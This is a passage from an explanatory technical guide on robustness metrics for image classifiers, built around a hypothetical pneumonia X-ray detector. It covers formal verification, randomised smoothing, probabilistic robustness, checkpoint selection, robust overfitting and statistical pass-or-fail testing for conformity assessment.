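The published standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) describes three steps. The tester writes the network as an exact mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method to check it. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

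One such method is abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges instead of single values. For example, a tiny model might read only two pixels, a and b, and answer "pneumonia" if its score, 3a − 2b, is above zero. Both pixels are 0.50 and each may change by up to 0.02, so each ranges from 0.48 to 0.52. The lowest possible score is 3 × 0.48 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.40. Since this is above zero, one calculation is enough to prove that the answer stays "pneumonia" under every permitted change.

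In larger networks, the calculated ranges tend to become wider than the true ones. If two parts of a network both pass on the value of pixel a, and a later part subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but a method that treats the two ranges as unrelated will allow anything from −0.04 to 0.04. After many layers, the range may include scores for both answers even though the network's actual answer never changes, and the result is inconclusive. Programs called solvers can avoid this by accounting exactly for all the possible combinations, but the computation required can grow very steeply with the size of the network.

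The company could combine formal proof with its attack results. Of the 95 X-rays that the detector classified correctly, PGD found a damaging change for 83. If a formal method then proves that 7 of the remaining 12 are safe and reaches no conclusion on the other 5, certified accuracy is 7%, robust accuracy under attack is 12%, and the detector's true accuracy against the best possible attack is between the two.

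These proofs are local, so each covers only inputs close to one image. ISO gives the example of proving that a network recognises one particular photograph of a car at every rotation within 5 degrees, and notes that the guarantee doesn't extend to other photographs. Global proofs, which cover all possible inputs, are more realistic for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a physical meaning and engineers can list the valid values. Defining every valid chest X-ray by its pixels would be very difficult.

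Certification doesn't remove the problem of constant answers. In *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, so that when it misclassified a photograph, it learned to give the same wrong answer for all slight variations of that photograph. The network's verified error fell sharply, but so did its accuracy on unaltered photographs. Compared with the method they had started from, a gentler version raised the certified percentage from 58.6% to 62.8% at an ε of 2/255 and lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 77.7%.

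#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing requires only the model's outputs. The tester makes many copies of an X-ray, adds random noise to each and takes the model's most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ (sigma). Let p be a cautious estimate of the share of copies that receive the most frequent answer. If p is above one half, nobody can change the majority answer with a perturbation smaller than:

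R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution, available in any statistics program. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32.

This R isn't comparable with the ε in the rest of the example, because it measures a perturbation by squaring the change in every pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of size 0.32 could change a single pixel by 0.32 or every pixel by about 0.0014, a third of one brightness step. The company's attack can change every pixel by 0.03, which is a perturbation of size 6.7, about twenty times what the certificate covers.

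The method requires a lot of computation, because a useful estimate of p can take thousands of runs per image. Because the certificate depends on a sample, it holds only with a stated level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The certificate also applies to the majority answer, not to the original model. A hospital would get the certified behaviour only if the device repeated the noisy vote for every patient, which might be too slow for an emergency department.

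### Probabilistic robustness

PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is random

Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the model gives the right answer when the perturbation is random. Attacks and proofs instead deal with the worst case, which may be extremely unlikely to occur by accident. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents probabilistic robustness as a bridge between average-case and worst-case measures, because the model has to withstand most perturbations but not all. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 229 trained models, uses the formula above.

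*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) points out that this probability can rarely be calculated exactly. The simplest way to estimate it is to count how often the model is correct on noisy copies of an input. If the tester makes 1,000 noisy copies of an X-ray and the model classifies 998 of them correctly, PR is about 99.8% for that X-ray. This method requires only the model's outputs, but the tester has to run the model a thousand times per image.

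The average PR over all the test images is the robust accuracy that the tester should expect under the same noise. For the pneumonia detector, the average is therefore about 93%, which the company already knew. The extra runs are useful because they show how the failures are spread across the images. Suppose that 85 of the 100 X-rays have a PR of at least 99%. Nearly all the failures then come from the other 15, and the company can examine those X-rays to see what they have in common.

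*Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (Mu and Lim, 2024) turns this into a metric for the whole model by estimating the share of inputs for which the chance of failure is below a limit, set at 1 in 10,000. Mu and Lim draw random perturbations of each input until a statistical test shows whether the chance is above or below the limit. Their formula compares the model's answer on each perturbed input with its answer on the original input, whereas the PRBench formula compares it with the correct label. A model that always gives the same answer would score 100% with Mu and Lim's formula and 50% with PRBench's, so any report of probabilistic robustness has to state which formula it uses.

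Counting becomes impractical for very rare failures. If the model fails on one in a million perturbed copies of an input, a test of a thousand copies will almost certainly show no failures. The draft ISO/IEC standard mentions multi-level splitting as an alternative. The tester draws random perturbations, keeps the tenth that bring the model closest to a wrong answer, and draws new ones that are at least as close. If failures appear after six such rounds, the estimated chance of failure is one tenth to the sixth power, or one in a million. This method requires the model's scores as well as its answers.

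The probability applies only to the noise the tester chose, so a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 under random pixel noise is very weak evidence of how often the model fails under motion blur.

### Three detectors and seven results

Suppose the company also has a second detector, which it trained on adversarial examples, and that it compares both with the device that always outputs "no pneumonia". The results might look like this:

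| Metric | Standard detector | Attack-trained detector | Always "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal images | 95% | 86% | 50% |
| Performance drop under noise | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
| Failure rate on noisy pairs | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy under noise | 93% | 85% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy under attack | 12% | 60% | 50% |
| Certified accuracy | 7% | 41% | 50% |
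| Images with a PR of at least 99% | 85% | 82% | 50% |

The standard detector, the attack-trained detector and a device that gives the same answer for every image all pass a requirement that performance fall by no more than five points. Only the standard detector passes a requirement of 90% robust accuracy under noise. If the requirement is 50% under attack, the standard detector fails and the other two pass. The same-answer device also has the highest certified accuracy. Always giving the same answer is enough to reach 50% accuracy when two classes are equally common, so passing a threshold at or below that level doesn't show that a detector works.

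Real models disagree in similar ways. Mu and Lim tested several training methods on CIFAR-10, using PGD for the attacks:

| Training method | Accuracy | Attack failed | Failure chance below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.38% | 1.25% | 84.20% |
| Training on PGD attacks | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.90% |
| Training for probabilistic robustness | 93.82% | 0.71% | 90.63% |

PGD made the model with standard training fail on nearly every image. Yet for most images, fewer than one in 10,000 random changes would have caused a failure. The model with the best probabilistic robustness of the three had the worst result under attack. A company that expects noisy scanners might reasonably choose this model, but one that expects fraud should not.

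### Absolute and comparative metrics

A team choosing between twenty checkpoints needs only a metric that ranks them correctly. In a pass-or-fail test, an assessor compares the result with a threshold, so the value must be meaningful without comparison to a second model. "The device classifies 93% of noisy images correctly" meets this condition, as long as the report specifies the noise. Metrics that meet it are absolute, and those that only rank models are comparative.

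Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 makes a similar division. For performance drop, failure rate and the probability of failure, a system counts as robust if its result is below the threshold. For two other groups of methods, the draft recommends comparing models rather than using the result "in isolation as an absolute assessment".

The draft calls the first of these groups separability metrics. Its example is the smallest perturbation, estimated from the local slope. This estimate is a distance, but it may be too high by an unknown amount, so it isn't a reliable absolute measure. A checkpoint that scores 0.04 is probably more robust than one that scores 0.02, but its score doesn't show that it meets a requirement of 0.03.

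The other group is curvature analysis. When a network processes a set of images, its outputs form a surface in a space with many dimensions. The method measures how sharply this surface bends, on the theory that a flatter surface makes the network less sensitive to input changes. The theory assumes that the data lie on a fairly simple surface. Even if they do, nobody knows how much curvature is acceptable in a pneumonia detector.

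Yu and colleagues proposed a score that has the same limitation. They search for the perturbation that changes the model's output probabilities the most, measure the change with a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and divide one by the result. A higher score means a more stable model. They tested the score on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, alongside robust accuracy under a 30-step PGD attack:

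| Network | Training | Score | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FcNet | No defence | 73.36 | 0.73% |
| FcNet | Strong adversarial training | 297.2 | 82.9% |
| LeNet | No defence | 93.8 | 2.82% |
| LeNet | Basic adversarial training | 264.7 | 51.8% |
| LeNet | Strong adversarial training | 958.4 | 92.3% |

The score ranks these five models in the same order as the attack does. But robust accuracy rises by 31 points as the score goes from 265 to 297, and by only 9 as it goes from 297 to 958, so a hospital could not interpret a threshold of 300. The team also had to correct a technical flaw in the score. Enlarging all the weights in a network by the same factor can leave every answer unchanged but alter the probabilities, and therefore the score. An assessor could hardly accept this, because a company could improve its score without changing any diagnosis.

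The draft also includes Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's output probabilities are. With two classes, it is 1 bit if the model gives each a probability of 50%, and about 0.08 bits if it gives one of them 99%. Another measure, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the model many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The draft associates low entropy and low variation with robustness, but neither is a probability of failure, and a model can be confidently and consistently wrong. Both measures are better suited to finding images that should be examined more closely.

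Cross-validation, which the draft also describes, trains a new model on each of several subsets of the data and compares the models' performance. The comparison can help a team choose a training method, but it can't assess a finished device, since each round produces a different model.

A company could still build a pass-or-fail rule on a comparative metric by requiring the new model to score at least as well as one already in use. For comparisons of stability, ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires that both networks perform the same task and that the tester check the same property over the same range of inputs. Passing would show only that the new model is no worse than the old one on that metric, so a model that isn't very robust could pass if the old one wasn't very robust either.

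A company that wants to use one formula for both tuning and testing can choose an absolute metric, because any value that an assessor can compare with a threshold can also rank checkpoints. A comparative metric can guide the tuning, but the company will need something else for the test.

### Taking the perturbation strength from the data

Even an absolute metric depends on the strength of the perturbation, which somebody has to choose. Siedel and colleagues, some of whom work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, tried to derive that strength from the dataset. They were concerned with machinery, whose manufacturers must assess the risk of failures but often don't know what disturbances to expect.

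The method starts with the two most similar data points that belong to different classes. For X-rays, these are the pneumonia image and the healthy image that are closest to each other when compared pixel by pixel. Half the distance between them is the noise limit, ε_min. If noise moves images no further than this, the noisy versions of a pneumonia image cannot overlap with those of a healthy one, so in theory a classifier could get all of them right.

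The tester then measures the model's accuracy on the original test data, adds random noise up to ε_min, measures the accuracy again and calculates the minimal separation corruption robustness, or MSCR:

MSCR = (robust accuracy at ε_min − clean accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy

The result is the relative drop in accuracy with the sign reversed. Zero means that noise doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and −10% means that the model loses a tenth of it. Since a perfect classifier would lose no accuracy at this noise level, the researchers interpret a negative value as an avoidable loss. Calculating the metric requires labels, the model's outputs and comparing every pair of images from different classes, which can be slow for large collections.

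On CIFAR-10, ε_min was 0.106, or 27 of 255 colour steps. The team trained models with different amounts of noise and averaged the results over 20 runs:

| Noise limit in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε_min | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 (ε_min) | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

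MSCR improves steadily as the training noise increases, as the researchers expected of a metric that tracks robustness. It can be positive because misclassified images tend to lie close to the boundary between classes, where a little noise can push them to the correct side.

The last row shows the danger of tuning on MSCR alone. The model with the best MSCR is the least accurate in the table on clean images, and on noisy images it is about four points less accurate than the model trained at 0.07. A team that picked its checkpoint by MSCR would get a worse product than one that used plain robust accuracy, even if both used the same noise.

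It is also doubtful whether ε_min is a natural place to set the limit. Siedel and colleagues saw no sudden fall in accuracy around it and concluded that other noise levels would work as well. They recommend testing with the real disturbances if these are known. For the pneumonia device, one mislabelled X-ray next to an almost identical image with the correct label could shrink ε_min to nearly zero, because ε_min depends on the closest pair in the dataset and doesn't measure how noisy a scanner is.

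For CIFAR-10, the researchers measured the distance across the training and test sets together. That is harmless in a study of the metric itself, but if a company set the noise for tuning this way, its test images would have influenced development before the test began.

### Which metrics suit tuning and testing

A team may measure dozens of checkpoints during tuning but needs to test the finished device only once, so a metric that is too slow for tuning may still be practical for conformity testing.

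| Metric | Needs | Tuning | Pass-or-fail test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Labels, outputs | Suitable alongside accuracy | Suitable with a minimum accuracy |
| Failure rate on pairs | Outputs only | Suitable alongside accuracy, especially if labels are scarce | Suitable for stability, with a minimum accuracy |
| Robust accuracy under noise | Labels, outputs | Suitable and cheap | Suitable for the stated noise |
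| Robust accuracy under attack | Labels, usually internals | Suitable but slower | Suitable if the attack is strong and fully specified |
| Smallest perturbation, estimated from local slope | Internals | Suitable for ranking | Unsuitable alone |
| Curvature, or largest change in probabilities | Internals | Suitable for ranking | Unsuitable alone |
| Certified accuracy by formal proof | Labels, internals | Practical mainly for small networks | Suitable where the proof is feasible |
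| Certified accuracy by randomised smoothing | Labels, outputs, many runs | Usually too slow except for a shortlist | Suitable if the product uses the majority answer |
| Probabilistic robustness | Labels (for the PRBench version), outputs, many runs | Suitable for a shortlist | Suitable for the stated noise |
| MSCR | Labels, outputs, distances between images | Suitable alongside accuracy | Weak unless ε_min matches realistic noise |

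## Using robustness metrics while a model is being trained

Developers can use a robustness metric during training in two ways. They can measure each saved version of the model and keep the best, or they can change the models that training produces by building the metric, or an approximation of it, into the loss that the training algorithm lowers.

### Choosing between checkpoints

Suppose the makers of the pneumonia detector tune it on the share of noisy X-rays that it classifies correctly. They might proceed as follows:

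1. Before training, fix the metric and the noise, and set aside validation X-rays that the training algorithm never sees.
2. After each epoch (one pass through the training images), save a checkpoint and count its correct answers on noisy copies of the validation X-rays.
3. If the score hasn't improved for ten epochs, stop training and go back to the best checkpoint. This is called early stopping.
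4. Repeat the run with other hyperparameters, such as a lower learning rate (which makes each shift of the parameters smaller), or with different data augmentation, such as noise on half of the training images.
5. Compare the best checkpoints from all the runs and keep the one with the highest score.

The team should use the same noisy copies each time, because with new noise for each checkpoint, some of the differences between scores would be due to chance. With ten settings and twenty checkpoints each, the team compares 200 models, so the best score will probably overstate that model's robustness slightly.

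Augmenting the training data can have a large effect on a model's robustness score. Mostafa and colleagues retrained models with the same kinds of image transformation they used to score them, and reported an average gain of 17 points on their robustness metric. That gain is weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of transformation.

The usual measure of robustness to deliberate attacks is robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation data. It doesn't use its own audit metrics to choose the checkpoint, so the audit doesn't measure something the tuning has already favoured.

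### Building the metric into the loss

A training algorithm needs a loss that changes smoothly. It can't work directly with a count of correct answers, because a tiny shift in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged and so doesn't show which direction is better.

Adversarial training uses the loss on attacked images. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise:

sum over all training images of the largest loss(f(x + δ), y) for any δ within ε

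For each batch, the algorithm attacks the current model, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Because each update changes the model, the attack must be run again for the next batch. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) found that this made training take up to seven times as much computation.

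Other methods use an estimate of R, the size of the smallest damaging perturbation, in the loss. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two of them. The simpler one estimates R from the local slope and adds a penalty of γ − R to the ordinary loss for every image whose R is below a chosen minimum, γ. If γ is 0.05, an X-ray with an R of 0.02 adds a penalty of 0.03, and one with an R of 0.06 adds nothing. The more complex method searches for the boundary between classes in several steps, which is more accurate but much slower.

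Certified training, such as the method of Xu and colleagues, works with regions around the training images instead of single attacked copies.

All these losses use the training images, so a team that includes robustness in the loss still needs validation data to decide when to stop training.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, performance on unseen data tends to keep improving, so the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this isn't true of adversarial training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an ε of 8/255 and followed its robust accuracy on test images. Shortly after they lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8%. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the model was still improving on attacked training images.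 They call this robust overfitting, and it appeared on other datasets too:

| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs, and the ImageNet result varied a lot from one epoch to the next.

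Rice and colleagues found these peaks by looking at the test images, which a company preparing for an independent test must not do. They therefore ran another CIFAR-10 experiment and held back 1,000 training images for validation. The checkpoint that did best on those images had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. A fairly small validation set was enough to find a nearly optimal stopping point.

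They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, such as covering part of each training image or blending pairs of images. When training ran to the end, none of these worked better than stopping early. Combining early stopping with extra images labelled by another classifier worked better than early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%.

The stopping point even affected which training method looked best. With early stopping, plain PGD training did as well as TRADES, a newer method with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% that researchers had regarded as a substantial advance on PGD training.

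Robust overfitting still occurs. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows it on CIFAR-10, where it is worse for large perturbations and fairly mild at an ε of 2/255. Some training methods avoid it. With BETA-AT, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the last checkpoint is about as good as the best one. Its best checkpoint is only comparable to those of older methods, so the main benefit is that the team no longer has to stop training at the right moment.

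A related failure shows why ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to the best checkpoint. Training against a one-step attack is cheap, but the model can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness while still doing well on normal images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested four one-step training methods on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255. The final test used AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that has become a standard benchmark:

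| Training method | Accuracy on normal images | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.89% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM | 80.14% | 35.77% |
| N-FGSM | 74.73% | 41.65% |
| lᵖ-FGSM | 79.81% | 42.43% |

A team choosing by ordinary accuracy would keep the first model, which has no robustness at all.

### Choosing a model for a new hospital

The team can't simulate an unseen hospital the way it can simulate an attack on its validation images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied how to choose a model in this situation. The researchers used seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others with nine algorithms and twenty random hyperparameter settings, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

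They compared three selection rules. For a detector trained on X-rays from hospitals A, B and C and intended for hospital D, the rules would be:

- **Pooled validation:** hold back some X-rays from A, B and C, and choose the model that does best on all of them together.
- **Leave one out:** train on two of the hospitals, measure on the third, and repeat for each hospital. Choose the settings with the best average and retrain on all three.
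- **Oracle:** choose the model that does best on labelled X-rays from D. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid benchmark because it uses the domain that is supposed to be unseen.

The table shows the accuracy on the hidden domains for plain training, which simply minimises the average error, and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that work in the same way in every domain:

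| Selection rule | Plain training, average of seven datasets | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one out | 63.8% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Under any one rule for choosing settings, no algorithm beat plain training by more than a point on average, but changing the rule shifted plain training's score by up to five points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings.

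Most of the gap between the first two rules comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the relation between images and labels changes from domain to domain. On the other six datasets, plain training did less than one point worse on average with the leave-one-out rule than with the other. The effect on real X-rays might therefore be much smaller than the averages suggest.

Recent work on medical images supports this. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, tuned models that outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions. They chose the settings on validation images from the training source, then tested the models on images from other sources. In five of six searches, the chosen setting was not the best on at least one test set. In one search on polyps, for example, the chosen learning rate scored 0.720 on one outside collection and another rate scored 0.729,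 on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct outline. But the chosen rate had the best average across all three outside collections, at 0.757 against 0.744 for the runner-up. Kutlusan and Li do not claim that choosing settings on validation data measurably worsens performance.

A shift does not harm model selection if it affects all candidates equally. If every checkpoint loses ten points at hospital D, the best one at A, B and C is still the best at D. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) makes this argument with protein data and finds that selection fails when the shift changes the candidates' ranking. On one dataset, the model chosen by validation had a mean squared error of 22.92, while the best available model had 20.58.

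Making the validation data more like the new conditions doesn't always help. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on combinations of image attributes that were missing from the training data. Choosing models by their accuracy on one held-out combination left them an average of 9.97 points short of the best choice, slightly worse than the 9.26 points for ordinary validation. A single held-out combination, like a single held-out hospital, may not be typical of the rest.

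If the team has unlabelled X-rays from the new hospital, it can reweight its validation data instead. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this method, which dates from 2007. Suppose portable scanners took 20% of the validation X-rays but 60% of the X-rays at hospital D. Each portable X-ray in the validation data then gets a weight of 3, and each of the others gets a weight of 0.5. The method assumes that the same image would have the same diagnosis at hospital D as in the validation data, and it can't help with a type of scanner that is missing from the validation data.

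The choice of target also matters. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) compared ways to pick the training runs with the smallest gap between results on training images and on corrupted test images. Picking runs by how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change worked better than picking them by ordinary validation accuracy, with an average regret of 0.132 against 0.178 (zero would mean always picking the best run). But a small gap, like a small performance drop, doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

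### Cheaper versions of the metric

A 30-step attack on 5,000 validation X-rays takes about 150,000 runs of the model and as many gradient calculations. For 200 candidates, that is 30 million of each. Using five steps and 500 X-rays would cut the work by a factor of 60. Teams also save computation by using fewer kinds of attack or, for probabilistic robustness, fewer noisy copies of each image.

Using fewer images mostly makes the scores less precise. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, chance can move a score by about three percentage points in either direction. Checkpoints tested on the same images share much of this random error, so their ranking is more reliable than their individual scores. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the full AutoAttack on only 1,024 validation images.

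Weakening the attack is riskier. It may do little harm if all the scores rise by a similar amount. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced version of AutoAttack and got accuracies about half a point above those on the public leaderboard. But the lᵖ-FGSM model in the table above scored 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack, about nine points more than under AutoAttack.

Some models also resist weak attacks much better than strong ones. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts how researchers discovered gradient masking, in which the model's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though damaging changes exist. A team that uses a weak attack to pick its checkpoint could choose a model because of this flaw.

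*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared a test that takes little computation, based on FGSM and PGD, with AutoAttack on a varied collection of image classifiers. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The FGSM/PGD test gave similar scores to two groups of models that AutoAttack separated widely. Ordinary models with a long training schedule averaged 0.47 on the FGSM/PGD test and adversarially trained models averaged 0.52, but under AutoAttack the averages were 0.05 and 0.68. Because the adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack, the two tests must differ in more than the strength of the attack.

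A metric that uses no attack can do better than this. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports on an index that is about 30 times faster and measures how well a network separates the classes internally. Its rankings agreed with AutoAttack's with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.81, so about nine out of ten pairs of models were in the same order. Among twenty checkpoints, up to 18 of the 190 pairs would still be in the wrong order. Researchers had validated the index only on convolutional networks, one common type of image model.

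Tuning hyperparameters takes even more computation, because each setting needs its own training run. Mendes and colleagues covered 19,208 configurations, which took about 50,000 hours on graphics processors. They propose testing settings with a faster form of adversarial training, which uses an attack of one or a few steps, to predict which settings will work well with the slower form. They describe the results of the two as highly correlated, and their search was up to 2.1 times faster. The collapse of the FGSM model above is a reason for caution, because a setting that fails with a one-step attack might work well with PGD.

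A sensible compromise is to measure every candidate with the low-compute version of the metric, then measure the best five or ten with the full version. If the full version ranks those models very differently, the team should distrust the low-compute scores of the models it has already rejected.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Tuning for robustness often makes a model less accurate on normal inputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with one-step training, the lᵖ-FGSM model's accuracy on normal images fell from 89.02% to 71.12% as the training perturbation grew from 2/255 to 12/255. Certified training has a similar effect. At an ε of 8/255, Xu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 26.7% to 29.8%, but accuracy on normal images dropped from 51.3% to 47.6%.

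Training with random noise can offer a much better trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In experiments by Siedel and colleagues, light training noise reduced accuracy on clean images only very slightly.

The team has to decide how much ordinary accuracy it will give up. Suppose three checkpoints of the pneumonia detector have these scores:

| Checkpoint | Normal X-rays | Noisy X-rays |
|---|---|---|
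| 11 | 96% | 88% |
| 14 | 94% | 92% |
| 18 | 90% | 93% |

If the team looks only at noisy X-rays, it will choose checkpoint 18. Checkpoint 18 makes one fewer mistake than checkpoint 14 per hundred noisy X-rays, but four more per hundred normal ones. It would make fewer mistakes overall only in a hospital where more than four fifths of the X-rays are noisy.

Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, suggest setting a limit on accuracy loss and maximising robustness within it. With a limit of two points, the team would choose checkpoint 14. Duesterwald and colleagues also found that no single combination of settings works well everywhere, so each team has to search for its own.

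Better tuning can recover part of the loss. Mendes and colleagues trained models first on normal images and then on attacked ones, and allowed different hyperparameters in the two phases. On average, this reduced the lowest achievable error by 9% on normal images, by 5% on attacked images and by 6% when they optimised for both together. Some of the apparent trade-off may therefore come from using the same hyperparameters in both phases.

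### Spain's example of a robustness check

AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisor, includes a worked example in its guidance on robustness. A system reads complaints and flags those that are probably false. Small changes in wording should not change its answer, because a true complaint that the system flags as false might not receive proper attention. The provider checks this as follows:

1. Select equal numbers of true and false complaints from the verification data.
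2. Prepare a broad list of general Spanish words.
3. Use the list to make new versions of each complaint, with random changes to 5% of the words.
4. Compare the system's answers on the original and altered complaints.
5. Extend the check to the validation data.

AESIA uses "verification" and "validation" in the engineering sense here, and its validation step runs the system on real data.

In a complaint of 200 words, ten would change. The natural metric is the failure rate on perturbed pairs, and the provider should count changes from "true" to "false" separately because they do the most harm. Random changes can also alter the meaning, so the right answer may change too, for example if "stolen" becomes "borrowed". The example sets no limit on how many answers may change.

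Both checks use the same metric and perturbation but different complaints. If the team changes the system after a bad first check, the second set remains independent only as long as the team doesn't also change the system in response to the results on that set. In AESIA's other example, a system for deciding on promotions, the provider repeats the cycle until the system reaches the desired robustness in verification and validation, so both sets could end up guiding development.

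## Deciding whether a finished model passes

The conformity test has to establish whether the one model left after tuning is good enough. A high score on one batch of noisy X-rays isn't enough to show this, because the model might score lower on the next batch. The company needs to make a precise claim about the device, set the rules before anyone sees a result, and allow for luck in the choice of test images.

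### Stating the claim

Owotogbe and colleagues explain that a robustness assessment must specify what it assesses, how that thing should behave, under which conditions, and what result is acceptable. For the pneumonia device, the claim might be:

> Version 2.1 of the device correctly classifies at least 90% of adult chest X-rays taken on the scanners listed in the manual, after random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel is added.

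The claim applies only to version 2.1 of the device, and it doesn't cover children, blur or deliberate attacks.

The AI Act requires the threshold to be set in advance, and draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 bases it on the task, the domain, the use case and existing good practice. Other choices can change the verdict just as easily. If the device scored 89%, the company could remove the oldest scanner from the claim and perhaps reach 91%. The company should therefore also record in advance how many images it will use, how it will count images that the device refers to a radiologist, which groups must pass separately, and how many attempts it will allow itself.

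The company then draws new X-rays at random from the domain that the claim covers. If it took all 1,000 images from the nearest hospital, the result would apply only to that hospital. The images must also be independent of one another, so the company can't substitute ten noisy copies of each of 100 X-rays for 1,000 different X-rays. If the device misreads one copy, it will probably misread the other nine.

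### Why 92% passes and 91% fails

Suppose the device classifies 920 of 1,000 noisy X-rays correctly. Its true robust accuracy (its score over all the X-rays in the domain) could still be below 90% if the sample happened to contain many easy images. A hypothesis test calculates how likely a sample score of at least 92% would be if the true accuracy were below 90%.

The tester starts from the assumption that the device is not good enough, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. Among inadequate devices, the one most likely to pass by luck is only a hair below 90%, so the calculation uses 90%. The chance that such a device gets at least k out of n images right is:

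P = sum over i from k to n of C(n, i) × 0.9^i × 0.1^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n, and any statistics program can calculate the sum. If the company has set a limit of 5%, the device passes with 920 correct answers, because P is about 2%. With 910, P is about 16%, so the device fails even though its score is above 90%.

The same calculation can produce a lower limit for the true robust accuracy. At 95% confidence, the limit is 90.4% for a model with 920 correct answers and 89.4% for one with 910. A model needs at least 916 correct answers to pass.

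Smaller tests need higher scores:

| Noisy X-rays in the test | Correct answers needed | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 96.0% |
| 200 | 188 | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 916 | 91.6% |
| 5,000 | 4,536 | 90.7% |

A white paper from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), works through a similar case with a threshold of 90%. A system that scores 94% on 100 samples fails because P is 11.7%, but it passes with the same score on 200 samples because P falls to 3.2%.

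The burden of proof affects a company's incentive to test. A company might prefer to assume that its device is adequate and fail it only if the test clearly shows that its accuracy is below 90%. With 1,000 images, the device would pass with as few as 884 correct answers. With 100 images, it would pass with 85, so the company could improve its chances by testing less. If the company instead has to show that the device reaches 90%, a small test makes passing harder, which gives the company a reason to collect more data.

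### False acceptance and false rejection

The test can go wrong in two ways. False acceptance means passing a device whose true robust accuracy is below the threshold, and false rejection means failing one that meets it. The 5% limit applies only to false acceptance. The chance of false rejection depends on the number of images and on how far the device is above the threshold:

| True robust accuracy | Chance of passing with 100 images | Chance of passing with 1,000 images |
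|---|---|---|
| Just under 90% | 2% | 5% |
| 92% | 9% | 70% |
| 93% | 16% | 96% |
| 95% | 44% | Almost 100% |

A team that stops tuning as soon as its model's true robust accuracy reaches 90% will therefore fail the test about 19 times out of 20, so using the same threshold for tuning and testing is a mistake even from the company's point of view. The team needs to aim for about 93% or use a larger test.

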